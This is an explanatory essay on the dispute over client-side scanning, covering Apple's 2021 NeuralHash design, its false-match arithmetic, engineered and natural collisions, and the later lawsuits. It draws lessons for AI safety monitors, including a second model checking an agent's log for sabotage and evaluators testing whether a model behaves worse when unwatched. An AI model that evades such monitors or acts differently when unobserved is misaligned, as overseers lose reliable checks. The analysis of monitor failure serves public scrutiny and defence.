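# What the dispute over client-side scanning teaches about trusting AI safety monitors

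## Scanning on the device, and the monitors AI companies run

Client-side scanning checks files or messages on a person's own phone or computer before the device encrypts or uploads them. In most proposals so far, the scanner looks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Apple announced such a system for its phones in August 2021 and gave it up sixteen months later. European governments have argued ever since about whether to require something similar. Few people in the dispute questioned the aim, but they disagreed about how often the scanner would be wrong, who would write the secret list it relied on, what else it might one day look for, and how outsiders could check any of this.

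Companies that build AI models now run their own monitors. Some check conversations for signs that a user wants help with a weapon, and others track what an AI agent does on a computer. Some lessons of the scanning dispute do not apply to these monitors because they differ from phone scanners, but the people who have to rely on them have much the same worries.

### Why the scanning moved to the phone

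The older practice was to match pictures on a company's servers. In December 2009 Microsoft donated its PhotoDNA program to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives reports of CSAM and keeps lists of fingerprints of it (Microsoft, 2009). PhotoDNA reduces a picture to a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of pictures that investigators have already identified. Possessing those pictures is a crime in many countries, but a company can keep their fingerprints. *Bugs in our Pockets*, a report by fourteen security researchers (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), describes the routine. The company gives its fingerprinting program to a curator such as NCMEC and gets back a list of fingerprints. It checks every upload against the list, may pass suspected matches to human reviewers, and reports confirmed ones as the law requires.

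The practice spread widely. Yearly reports to NCMEC rose from slightly more than 100,000 in 2010 to more than 20 million in 2020, according to Farid's *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021). NCMEC credits much of the rise to tools like PhotoDNA, which Farid helped develop. The figures don't show how many reports led to an arrest or a rescue, and Abelson and colleagues complain that proper statistics on outcomes do not exist.

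All of this depends on the server being able to see the picture. Ordinary web encryption protects a message on its way to the company, which holds a key and can read what arrives. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, defines end-to-end encryption as encryption in which only the sender and the recipients the sender has authorised have the keys. The company then carries only scrambled data, and the fingerprint of scrambled data matches nothing on any list. Facebook's services produced over 20 million of the 2020 reports, most of them through automatic matching, and Facebook was planning to encrypt all its messaging end to end. Farid concluded that full encryption would make the existing tools useless there.

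Client-side scanning does the comparison on the sender's or recipient's device, where the picture is still readable. Abelson and colleagues compare the server routine with the device routine and find the steps nearly identical. The main change is that the company installs the list and the matching program on everybody's device through ordinary software updates. They think this small change in procedure matters a great deal. Unlike antivirus software, which searches a person's files for the owner's benefit, a client-side scanner searches them on somebody else's behalf and can reach files that would never have left the device.

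Farid concludes nearly the opposite. He thinks matching on the device respects privacy more, because the company learns nothing about a picture unless it matches. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Farid is describing what the company sees when the system runs as designed, while Abelson and colleagues are worried about what the same system could do after a change to the list or another software update. Nothing in the design Farid describes addresses that concern.

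### Fingerprints, matches and mistakes

Computer scientists call these fingerprints hashes, and there are two kinds. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies. Farid runs his article's title through MD5, an older cryptographic hash function, and gets a 32-character string beginning 7b2cc72c. When he changes the first capital "A" to lowercase, the string begins 6df033f2 and the rest looks unrelated too. This sensitivity makes false matches extremely unlikely, but changing a single pixel also prevents a true match, and many websites resize every picture people post. A perceptual hash is designed to stay the same, or nearly so, after an image is resized or recompressed.

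In a simplified version, a program shrinks every photograph to eight squares and measures the brightness of each, from 0 for black to 255 for white. It then writes 1 for each square lighter than the average of the eight and 0 for each darker one. The first photograph below is on the reference list, the set of fingerprints, examples or rules that defines what a monitor looks for.

| Photograph | Brightness of the eight squares | Average | Fingerprint |
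| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The listed one | 200, 190, 60, 50, 210, 128, 180, 40 | 132 | 11001010 |
| A lightly compressed copy | 198, 193, 57, 52, 207, 129, 181, 41 | 132 | 11001010 |
| A heavily compressed copy | 197, 188, 63, 53, 206, 134, 177, 44 | 133 | 11001110 |
| An unrelated photograph | 150, 240, 90, 20, 130, 10, 250, 110 | 125 | 11001010 |

A match occurs when the fingerprint of a user's picture agrees with one on the list. The lightly compressed copy matches, although all eight of its brightness values have changed. The heavily compressed copy does not match, because its sixth square has drifted from just below the average to just above it. This is a false negative, meaning the monitor missed something it was supposed to catch. The unrelated photograph matches, which is a false positive, an alarm on something harmless. A collision occurs when two visibly different images have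 the same fingerprint, or fingerprints close enough to count as a match. It is engineered if somebody altered either image, and natural otherwise.

Eight bits allow only 256 fingerprints, so among any 257 photographs at least two must share one. Real systems use far longer fingerprints, such as the 256-bit ones in PDQ, which Facebook published in 2019. The extra length makes false matches much less likely but cannot prevent them by itself, because photographs are not random. Farid describes a simple colour-based hash with about 10<sup>260</sup> possible values and notes that two different landscapes, each with blue sky over green hills, would still probably be close enough to match.

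The operator decides what counts as "close enough." If the toy program accepts fingerprints that differ in one bit, it catches the heavily compressed copy, but nine of the 256 possible fingerprints now count as a match instead of one. With two bits of tolerance, 37 do. In real systems too, a looser setting finds more altered copies and raises more false alarms. Farid writes that even one false match in 10,000 is untenable on a platform with billions of uploads a day. At that rate, every billion pictures would produce 100,000 false alarms.

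Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, cautions in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) that the method measures how similar two images look without identifying what they show. Pictures of different objects can therefore match if they look alike, while two very different pictures of the same object will not.

An operator needs a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, to detect material that nobody has listed yet. Classifiers matter more to AI companies than fingerprints do, because dangerous requests rarely repeat the same wording.

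### The dispute from 2021 to 2026

Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children*, published in August 2021, described a program that would check photographs on the phone, as they were being uploaded to iCloud, against a list from NCMEC and other child-safety organisations. Privacy advocates such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the technology could track other things as well (Fortune, 2021). On 3 September Apple postponed the plan to "collect input and make improvements" (Silicon Republic, *Apple postpones new features to detect child sexual abuse material*, 2021). It withdrew the plan on 7 December 2022, saying that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data" (MacRumors, *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos*, 2022). The same day, it announced optional end-to-end encryption for most iCloud data, including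 photographs (Fortune, 2022). Also in 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation that extended to scanning encrypted messages, but negotiators have since provisionally removed encrypted content from it, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* allows notices requiring a company to use accredited technology to find child abuse content "whether communicated publicly or privately". No accredited tool seems to exist yet. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that the accuracy standards for accreditation took effect only in September 2026 and that Ofcom has not announced any accredited tool. That November, Ofcom also said that the Act gives it no power to regulate devices.

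Apple never switched its scanner on, and by early December 2026 neither the EU nor the UK had compelled anyone else to build one. As a result, the dispute's evidence about scanning on the device is limited mostly to analysis of a published design, tests of its parts, and predictions about how governments and companies would behave once it existed. Server-side matching, by contrast, has a record of more than fifteen years.

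### Four kinds of AI safety monitor

An AI safety monitor is a system that checks an AI model's inputs, outputs, users or actions for signs of danger. The term covers several rather different systems, and it helps to sort them by what they check.

| What the monitor watches | An illustration | Who or what is under watch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single prompts and answers | A classifier reads a question about a toxin together with the model's draft answer, and blocks the answer | People |
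| Accounts over time | A program flags an account after a month of questions about breaking into other people's networks | People |
| The model's own actions | A second model reads the log of an AI agent that is editing software, and looks for sabotage | A machine |
| A company's safety work | Outside evaluators with inside access check whether the company's tests support its public statements | A company |

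The privacy objection to phone scanning applies in full to the monitors that watch people. Someone typing to a chatbot may be describing an illness or a marriage, and a false alarm can put that conversation in front of a stranger. Reading an AI agent's log doesn't directly invade anyone's privacy, but the log may well contain the e-mails and files of the person the agent is working for, and the objection applies to those. A company under outside evaluation has secrets too, but they are mostly commercial, and unlike a phone owner, the company can negotiate over who sees them.

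The objection that Apple's scanner would have run on the user's phone does not apply even to the AI monitors that watch people. A conversation with a chatbot ordinarily reaches the company in readable form, because the model needs the text to answer. The company can therefore monitor it without breaking encryption or searching the user's device. In this respect, a prompt classifier resembles PhotoDNA on a server far more than it resembles the scanner Apple proposed. But much of the criticism of Apple's plan was about the list, the error rate and the temptation to search for more kinds of material, and moving the program to a server resolves none of those concerns.

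Monitors also tend to require something that is dangerous to hold, which for monitors that read prompts is knowledge. A classifier for requests about biological weapons, for example, has to distinguish a student who asks how a virus spreads from somebody who wants help making one spread faster. To train it, its builders need examples of both, including some idea of what a really useful answer would contain. The resulting collection would be useful to the people they want to stop. CSAM scanning has the same problem, but also a partial solution. NCMEC has legal protection to keep the images, and everybody else works from fingerprints designed so that nobody can rebuild the picture from them. Examples in plain language have no equivalent safe substitute. Training a classifier on them hides them only in part. Abelson and colleagues warn that an adversary who has a trained model on a device may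 be able to extract the model, and perhaps some of its training data.

The access that outside evaluators need is dangerous because a spy would ask for much the same. For example, evaluators can't use the public product to test whether an unreleased model behaves worse when it has no sign that anyone is watching. They need the model itself, probably with some safeguards off, as well as internal records and staff who are free to talk to them. Whoever holds a reference list, or the access that a monitor depends on, is its custodian, and everyone else has to trust that body.

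Before Apple announced anything, Paul Rosenzweig's August 2020 Lawfare analysis, *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning*, asked who would decide what goes on the list of material to scan for and who could audit it. Abelson and colleagues asked what would stop a government from adding lawful material it disliked. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* lists the method's limitations, including false matches, missed matches, deliberate interference and the need to trust databases that are hard to scrutinise. These concerns raise four questions that apply as much to an AI safety monitor as to a phone. Can the system make mistakes, or can someone cause them deliberately? Who holds its secrets? Can its purpose expand beyond the one people accepted, which critics call mission creep? And how far can an outsider check that it does what its operator says and nothing else, which is known as auditability?

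## How Apple's 2021 design was meant to work

Apple wanted to find accounts that held collections of known abuse pictures, learn nothing about anyone else's photographs, and keep the list of known pictures secret even from the phones that used it. Apple (2021) wrote in its *Security Threat Model Review* that the scanner would not fingerprint any pictures on a phone where iCloud Photos, the company's online photo store, was switched off.

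### From photograph to sealed voucher

NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash, gives each photograph a 96-bit fingerprint. A neural network first converts the picture into a long list of numbers, and similar-looking pictures get similar numbers. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) describes the next step, hyperplane hashing, which reduces those numbers to 96 bits. This is roughly like placing each picture as a point on a map crossed by 96 straight lines. Each bit records which side of one line the point is on. Cropping a picture slightly or turning it black and white moves the point a little, but usually not across a line.

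Apple stressed that it had not trained NeuralHash on abuse images and that the program could not identify what a new picture showed. Because the program worked without identifying content, it would search for any image Apple put on the list. Eric Rescorla, on his blog Educated Guesswork, gives the example of a digital artwork. If Apple had listed it, the system would have found everyone who had made a copy.

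The rest of the system matches only identical fingerprints, so NeuralHash has to produce the same fingerprint for an image even after cropping or recompression.

Apple planned to ship the same list of fingerprints to every phone as part of the operating system. The list would include only fingerprints that child-safety organisations in two separate jurisdictions had both supplied. Before shipping the list, Apple would blind it by scrambling every fingerprint with a secret number kept on its own servers.

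The comparison then uses private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding which items two parties both hold without revealing the rest. If Apple lists fingerprints 12 and 31, and a phone holds pictures with fingerprints 12 and 18, Apple's server should learn that one picture matches and nothing about the other. The phone should learn nothing. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the protocol, and its main idea can be shown with ordinary multiplication.

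Suppose Apple's secret number is 7. Apple multiplies the listed fingerprint 12 by 7 and ships the result, 84, to phones. A phone with a picture whose fingerprint is also 12 looks up that entry and picks a random number, say 5. It locks the voucher for that picture with the key 84 × 5 = 420 and sends along a hint, 12 × 5 = 60. The server multiplies the hint by 7 to get the key, 60 × 7 = 420. If a picture with fingerprint 18 leads the phone to the same entry, the phone again locks the voucher with 420, but the hint is 18 × 5 = 90. The server then gets 90 × 7 = 630, which doesn't unlock the voucher.

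In this toy version, the phone could divide 84 by 12 to find the 7. The real protocol replaces the numbers with points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying is quick and nobody knows a practical way to undo it. The phone therefore can't distinguish a real entry from the random filler in the list's empty slots. It goes through the same steps for every picture, produces vouchers of equal length and receives no result. Bhowmick and colleagues required this because a user who could see the match count change could use test pictures to work out what was on the list. The system misses a few matches because some fingerprints don't fit when the server packs the list. The server leaves out a small random share of the fingerprints, and that share changes with each update.

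The phone sends the safety voucher to iCloud with the photograph. The voucher contains the picture's fingerprint and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy. Both are encrypted in two layers (Pinkas, 2021, *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*). The outer layer is the lock in the example above, which the server can open only for a match. The inner layer is another lock, and only the phone has its key.

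### Thirty matches before anyone looks

The server can obtain the phone's key only in pieces, called shares. Threshold secret sharing splits a secret so that a set number of shares, the threshold, can rebuild it, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. Apple gives the example of a secret split into a thousand shares, any ten of which can rebuild it.

A straight line is enough for a threshold of two. If the secret is 4, the line could be y = 4 + 3x, where the 3 is chosen at random. Each share is a point on the line, such as (1, 7) or (2, 10). Anyone with both points can draw the line and find the secret where x is zero. A single point leaves every secret possible, because a line can pass through it and any value at x = 0. A threshold of three needs a parabola, and higher thresholds need curves of higher degree.

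In Apple's design, the phone puts one share of its key inside the outer layer of each voucher. When a voucher matches, the server can open that layer and get the share. Once the number of matches passes the match threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30, the server can rebuild the key and open the inner layer of the matching vouchers. It can't read the other vouchers because it can't open their outer layer.

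The server could still count the shares it collects, so an account with 12 matches would stand out from one with none. To hide the count, the phone replaces some vouchers with synthetic ones, which look like matches but carry random numbers instead of real shares. In an example from Decentralized Thoughts, a blog on cryptography and distributed computing, the threshold is 30 and the server receives 95 apparent matches, of which 25 are real and 70 synthetic. The server can't rebuild the key or determine how many of the matches are real. If the real matches pass the threshold, a decoding algorithm separates the real shares from the random numbers.

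Apple wrote that its servers would learn nothing about a user's photos below the threshold, which slightly overstates what the protocol achieves. Bhowmick and colleagues specify that the server learns which uploads are in the mixed pool of real and synthetic matches, and has only "some uncertainty" about which are which. How much uncertainty depends on how often a phone sends synthetic vouchers. Apple said that the number of synthetic vouchers would be in proportion to the threshold, but Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* criticizes the company for never quantifying the uncertainty or explaining how the phone would choose the vouchers.

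For an account above the threshold, the server would run a different perceptual hash on the low-resolution copies and compare the results with the known material again. Apple added this check to reject harmless pictures that somebody had altered to produce false NeuralHash matches. Only pictures that matched again would reach an Apple employee. The reviewer would decide only whether they showed child abuse and could not compare them with the originals, which Apple does not have. If they did show abuse, the reviewer would disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police. The user could appeal to get the account back.

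### The arithmetic behind one in a trillion

Apple compared 100 million photographs that were not CSAM with a list made from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. A separate test on about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography found none. Apple then assumed a higher rate of one false match per million photographs. It described this as a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, although the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one. Apple promised that, with a threshold of 30 matches, the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion.

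Anyone can check that promise by assuming that false matches are independent, meaning that one false match in a library doesn't make another more likely. The number of false matches then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If a library is expected to produce λ false matches, the chance of exactly k is e<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>k</sup>/k!, and the chance of a wrong flag is the sum of these terms from k = 30 upwards.

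At Apple's assumed rate, a library of 100,000 photographs would produce an average of 0.1 false matches (λ = 0.1). If one match were enough to flag an account, the owner would have a nearly 10 percent chance of being wrongly flagged. Requiring two matches cuts that chance to about 0.5 percent, and requiring three cuts it to about one in 6,500. With a threshold of thirty, the chance is negligible in practice, even for much larger libraries.

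| Photographs in the library | Expected false matches | Chance of 30 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 3 × 10<sup>62</sup> |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 in 7 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| 5.77 million | 5.77 | 1 in a trillion (10<sup>12</sup>) |
| 10 million | 10 | 1 in 4 million |

So the promise holds for libraries of up to roughly 5.8 million photographs if the thirtieth match opens the vouchers, or about 6.2 million if the thirty-first does. Apple's wording leaves it unclear which match is meant. Apple did not publish the size of its largest library, but it wrote that it had assumed every library was larger than that. At the error rate Apple actually measured, the limit would be above 190 million photographs.

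This result assumes that photographs match independently, but those in one person's library do not. People take several shots of the same scene, and near-identical pictures tend to have identical fingerprints. The protocol counts uploads, so two photographs with the same fingerprint count as two matches. In an extreme case, a library of 90,000 photographs might consist of 3,000 bursts of 30 nearly identical shots, where either all the pictures in a burst match or none do. The average number of false matches is the same as before, but a single falsely matched burst now reaches the threshold. If each burst has a one-in-a-million chance of matching falsely, the chance of a wrong flag is 3 in 1,000. With bursts of ten, three would have to match falsely, and the chance is about one in 8 million, still more than 100,000 times what Apple promised.

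Few photo libraries look like that, and Apple's figures may well have been safe for ordinary users. But Apple's test can't establish whether they were, because an average over 100 million photographs doesn't show how false matches cluster within one account. Someone who photographs similar objects against the same background all day might have a very different false-match rate from someone with a mixed family album.

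In *Revisiting First Impressions*, a response written days after Apple released the numbers, Sarah Jamie Lewis objected that the test's 100.5 million photographs were a small sample, given that WhatsApp alone reported 4.5 billion uploads a day in 2017. She also pointed out that Apple had not described the photographs or disclosed the length of the list. The length matters because every fingerprint added to the list gives an innocent picture one more chance to match.

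Her complaint about sample size is the weakest of these. Three false matches give only a rough estimate of the rate, but even a true average of 9 in 100 million would be far below the 100 that Apple assumed. The make-up of the sample matters more. At one false match per million, a test on 500,000 pornographic pictures would produce half a false match on average. Finding none therefore doesn't rule out a rate of several per million for legal pornography, the kind of legal picture people would least like a stranger to see.

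The later checks limit the damage from an error of this sort. A reviewer who opened thirty copies of a holiday snapshot would not report anyone to NCMEC, but an Apple employee would still have seen thirty of the owner's private pictures that the threshold was supposed to keep hidden. The extra hash might prevent even that, if it doesn't make the same mistakes as NeuralHash. Apple called it independent but published no figures on how often both hashes fail on the same image.

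### What the outside experts assessed

Apple published assessments by three academics, two of them cryptographers, all written in July 2021, before the public announcement. Mihir Bellare's *The Apple PSI Protocol* (2021) explains that a protocol needs a proof that it meets a mathematical definition of security, and that Apple had asked for more than one such proof. Boneh, a Stanford cryptographer, had already worked on the protocol with Apple's engineers, and their paper includes one proof. Bellare's *A Concrete-Security Analysis of the Apple PSI Protocol* (2021) adds another by a different method. It puts a numerical limit on an attacker's chance of success, which is evidence that the protocol is secure both in principle and with the key sizes Apple planned to use.

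Bellare's proof applies to an abstract model, and he writes that such a proof "does not cover everything that can go wrong in a real system." He analysed the basic protocol, without synthetic vouchers. He reasonably expected the full version to be at least as secure, but his analysis does not measure how well those vouchers hide the number of matches.

Benny Pinkas, a specialist in private set intersection at Bar-Ilan University, checked Apple's proofs and confirmed them. He calls the probability of a wrong match negligible, comparable to that of guessing an encryption key. He means that the cryptography will almost never mistake a fingerprint that is not on the list for one that is. This is consistent with Apple's three false matches, because two different photographs can have the same fingerprint, and the cryptography then correctly reports a match.

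The remaining assessment, David Forsyth's *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (2021), concerns the accuracy of the fingerprints. Forsyth, a computer-vision researcher, based his opinion on experimental material that Apple showed him. He judged it highly unlikely that harmless users would lose privacy. He called the rate of missed matches "moderate", but thought the system nearly certain to catch anyone who tried to store many known pictures. Both can be true because a system that missed one listed picture in five would still find about 40 matches in a collection of 50, which is above the reporting threshold of 30. Somebody with 20 listed pictures would never be reported, even if the system matched all of them. Apple accepted that limitation in return for fewer false alarms.

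These experts give good reason to believe that the cryptography would have worked. But none of them checked what was on the list, and the public couldn't check it either. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* treats this as the central problem.

### What Apple would have learned

The design had an advantage over the server-side matching that other companies already did, because Apple's server would have compared photographs without access to their contents.

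| The account holds | What a company learns from server-side matching | What Apple would have learned from its scanner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No listed pictures | It can read every photograph | Nothing about the content of any photograph |
| A few listed pictures | Which ones match | A pool of apparent matches, some of them synthetic |
| More listed pictures than the threshold allows | Which ones match, with the originals to hand | Low-resolution copies of the matching pictures |

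Pinkas called the design "an excellent balance between privacy and utility", and Forsyth knew of no approach that preserved privacy better. Some critics wrongly implied that Apple employees would browse through everyone's albums.

In August 2021 Apple did not yet offer end-to-end encryption for iCloud photographs, and it held keys that could open them. The voucher system limited what Apple would learn from the scanner, but Apple could still use its keys to open the stored photographs. The design would have been much more useful with end-to-end encryption, because Apple could then have found known abuse pictures without being able to read anything else. Apple introduced that encryption in December 2022 and cancelled the scanner the same day.

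### The withdrawal and the lawsuits

Apple explained its reasons more fully in a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, saying that scanning for one kind of content could lead to searches for other kinds. That decision harms the people whose abuse appears in the pictures. JB McCuskey, the attorney general of West Virginia, describes the images as a permanent record of a child's trauma and says the child is "revictimized every time the material is shared or viewed", according to Claims Journal's *West Virginia Sues Apple, Saying iCloud Distributed ‘Child Porn’* (2026).

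The complaint in *Jane Doe v. Apple, Inc*, filed in August 2024, concerns a nine-year-old whom strangers coerced into making abuse images of herself and uploading them to iCloud. The suit demands compensation and more investment in prevention. NeuralHash would probably not have helped at the time, because newly made pictures are not on any list of known abuse images.

The scanner was built for people like "Amy" and "Jessica", who sued Apple in December 2024 and said that old images of their abuse kept circulating through iCloud. They sued on behalf of a proposed class of 2,680 people and at first sought around $1.2 billion, which later filings raised to as much as $32.8 billion, as The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit* reports. They argued that Apple had designed a defective product because it could safely have used existing detection tools.

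A federal court in California dismissed their complaint in October 2025 because it differed too little from a similar suit the court had rejected earlier that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Sheds Suit Over Child Sex Abuse Material on iCloud System* (2025). The plaintiffs amended it, and Judge Noël Wise dismissed it for good in July 2026. She relied on Section 230, the US law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, so Apple did not have to show that it had been right to drop the scanner. She reasoned that a tool that detects CSAM has to review users' content, so a duty to install one would treat Apple as the publisher of that content.

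Judge Wise was unhappy with the result. She called the children in these images "the collateral damage of our ineffective legal landscape" and, as BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported, put the responsibility for protecting them on lawmakers. She noted that the law allows companies to search for the material but doesn't require them to. She accepted that millions of people would lose some privacy if it did.

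In *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows Section 230 cases, thinks she passed over that drawback too quickly. He argues that forced scanning of private files would create a new opening for bad actors, including governments that want to control their citizens. He also blames Apple for some of its own trouble, because announcing a scanner and then withdrawing it showed governments and plaintiffs that the company was willing to do what they wanted. The plaintiffs can't file the case again in the same court, but the dismissal lets them appeal to the Ninth Circuit, where Goldman says anything could happen.

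West Virginia's suit against Apple is still pending. In February 2026 the state's Attorney General accused Apple of breaking state law by knowingly letting people use iCloud to store and distribute CSAM. Apple replied that it has features to stop children from uploading or receiving nude images and that it keeps working on new protections. It tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that its reports to NCMEC meant it was acting under a federal officer, but the federal court disagreed and sent the case back to state court. Apple has filed notice that it will appeal, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials*.

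The state emphasizes that in 2023 Apple sent NCMEC 267 reports, while Google sent 1.47 million and Meta more than 30.6 million. These figures strongly suggest that Apple finds very little, but they are poor evidence of how much abuse material iCloud contains. A company that doesn't search will have little to report whatever its customers store, and pictures circulate on Meta's social networks in a way they don't in a private photo store. The state also alleges that Apple's internal communications called the company the "greatest platform for distributing child porn". If the case goes ahead in West Virginia, a state court will have to decide how much weight to give that remark and whether Section 230 protects Apple there as well.

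## Collisions: when different images get the same fingerprint

Apple based its threshold of thirty matches on an estimate of how often two different photographs get the same NeuralHash fingerprint. Researchers have since found natural collisions, which show how often a scanner might flag someone by chance. They have also engineered collisions, which an attacker could use to frame somebody or overwhelm Apple's reviewers with harmless pictures.

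Finding any two pictures with the same fingerprint is much easier than finding one that matches the fingerprint of a particular picture. Similarly, in a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over 50 percent, because 23 people form 253 pairs, while the chance that one of them was born on 1 January is only about 6 percent.

An ideal 96-bit hash would spread pictures evenly over all 2<sup>96</sup> possible fingerprints. Finding two pictures that collide, meaning they share a fingerprint, would take about 2<sup>48</sup> pictures, or 280 trillion. Matching one particular fingerprint would take about 2<sup>96</sup> pictures, and matching any of a million listed fingerprints would take about 2<sup>76</sup>. Two holiday snapshots that collide do no harm in a scanner if their fingerprint isn't on the list.

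### The collision of August 2021

On 18 August 2021, about two weeks after Apple announced the scanner, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working copy of NeuralHash. The code came from iOS 14.3, a version of the iPhone's operating system already on people's phones. Hours later, someone else produced two different images with the same fingerprint, according to a Motherboard article quoted by Tsai (2021).

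According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*, Apple told Motherboard that this was a generic version of NeuralHash and not the final one for iCloud Photos. Apple also pointed to the second hash and the human review. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, replied that if this version had collisions, he expected the final one to have them too. Apple never released a final version, so nobody can test its answer directly.

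Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, called the scanner a bad idea from the start. In *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021), he complained that Apple had thought about the cryptography and neglected "the adversarial context of the system as a whole". Eric Rescorla was much less alarmed. He answered the title question of Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* with "Not much".

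Rescorla's reason was that the two published images matched only each other. To frame someone, an attacker would need harmless-looking pictures that matched entries on Apple's list, so they would have to know some of the listed fingerprints as well as the algorithm. Security researchers had already assumed that the algorithm would become public. Apple had invited outsiders to inspect the code on the phone and confirm that it behaved as described, which would have been hard to do if Apple hid how NeuralHash worked. Rescorla was surprised only that a version was already on people's devices.

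He did not conclude that the system was safe from deliberate attack. In Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, he had called Apple's threshold calculation fairly reasonable for accidental matches but useless for deliberate ones. Thirty accidental matches in one photo library are improbable because each is rare, but someone who can make one false match on purpose can probably make thirty.

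Apple had three defences against this, and Rescorla found limits in each. Blinding the list can't hide a fingerprint from someone who already has the listed picture, so he expected some fingerprints to become known. The second hash would help only if pictures that collide under NeuralHash rarely collide under it too. Two hashes with completely different outputs can still fail together. For example, if Apple calculated the second fingerprint from the first, every collision in the first would carry over. The second hash also has to stay secret, although Apple could replace it without changing anything on the phones. Human reviewers would probably stop most false reports to the police, unless they had far too much to look at.

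Nicholas Weaver, another security researcher, thought the worst an attacker could do was "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images until they implement a filter". That fairly describes Apple's planned system as long as the reviewers do their job, but it applies much less well to a scanner that reports matches automatically.

Later research confirmed that people can engineer false matches. Diane Leblanc-Albarel and Bart Preneel, cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium, review this research in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security, 2026). In one set of experiments, changes too slight to notice gave an image the same NeuralHash fingerprint as a different image. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) also report engineered matches for Microsoft's program in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*. Research on both systems also found that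 altered copies of a listed picture can escape detection.

### Natural collisions, and why faces produce more

Collisions can also happen by accident. The day after the first engineered pair appeared, Brad Dwyer, co-founder of the computer-vision company Roboflow, searched for natural ones in ImageNet, a public collection of photographs for training and testing image recognition. He compared the fingerprints of 1.43 million pictures. Most of the matches were resized, recompressed or watermarked copies, which NeuralHash is supposed to match. Two pairs showed entirely different things, a nail and a ski in one and a hatchet and a nematode worm in the other.

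In Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), Dwyer concluded that NeuralHash worked better than he had expected. He reported two errors in two trillion comparisons, but he counted each pair twice, so the rate is two in about one trillion. If Apple's list had a million entries, a photograph like those in ImageNet would have about two chances in a million of a false match, compared with the one in a million Apple had assumed.

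Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found a far higher collision rate for faces. They took NeuralHash from an iPhone and ran it on CelebA, a public set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, and on a set of pictures without people. They chose faces because abuse images often contain them and because people keep many such photographs on their phones. They also tested blurred copies, since abusers sometimes blur faces to hide identities. When two fingerprints matched, they looked at the images and counted a false match only if the two were clearly different.

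| Pictures tested | Pictures processed before the first false match | False matches in the whole set | Equivalent length of an ideal hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without people | No false match | 0 | Not measurable |
| Faces, unblurred | 70,000 | 12 | 30.7 bits |
| Faces, lightly blurred | 38,000 | 12 | 30.6 bits |
| Faces, moderately blurred | 6,200 | 126 | 27.2 bits |
| Faces, heavily blurred | 3,100 | 270 | 26.0 bits |

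The first false match among unblurred faces came after about 2<sup>16</sup> pictures, whereas an ideal 96-bit hash would need 2<sup>48</sup>. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their work as the first to find exact natural collisions in NeuralHash, though Dwyer had already found two pairs among his ImageNet photographs. A pair of the celebrity faces was about 300 times as likely to collide as a pair of Dwyer's photographs.

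The last column of the table is based on the rate of false matches per pair of photographs. A set of 202,599 photographs contains about 20.5 billion pairs, so twelve false matches is a rate of one in 1.7 billion, which is what an ideal hash of about 31 bits would produce. For photographs of faces, the 96-bit NeuralHash therefore distinguishes pictures only about as well as an ideal hash a third as long.

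The reason is that portraits resemble one another. They cluster in one region of the map that NeuralHash divides with its 96 lines, and many of the lines don't split that region evenly. In an ideal hash, each bit would be 1 for about half of all pictures. Among the unblurred faces, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 for fewer than 35 percent or more than 65 percent of pictures, while none were that uneven for pictures without people. Many bits were also correlated across the portraits, so knowing one often helped to predict another. In 2021 Open Privacy had warned that an algorithm built for images in general might not treat all of them uniformly, a difference that Apple's published average could not have revealed.

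Apple told Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that it had reproduced all of their results and was looking for solutions, so there is little doubt about the counts. The two researchers also tested a changed version of NeuralHash that appeared on Macs around the end of 2023. Apple had cancelled the scanner a year earlier and has not said what NeuralHash is now for. The new version still produced false matches among unblurred faces, and more than 1,000 among heavily blurred ones.

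NeuralHash also missed many matches. CelebA contains at least 4,629 pictures that duplicate or closely resemble another picture in the set, and NeuralHash failed to match about two-thirds of them. If it missed listed pictures at that rate, somebody with 50 of them would produce only about 17 matches, well below the threshold of thirty. The rate probably overstates how often NeuralHash would miss listed pictures, because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel expected it to match photographs taken in very similar poses, whereas Apple built it to recognise copies of a single photograph.

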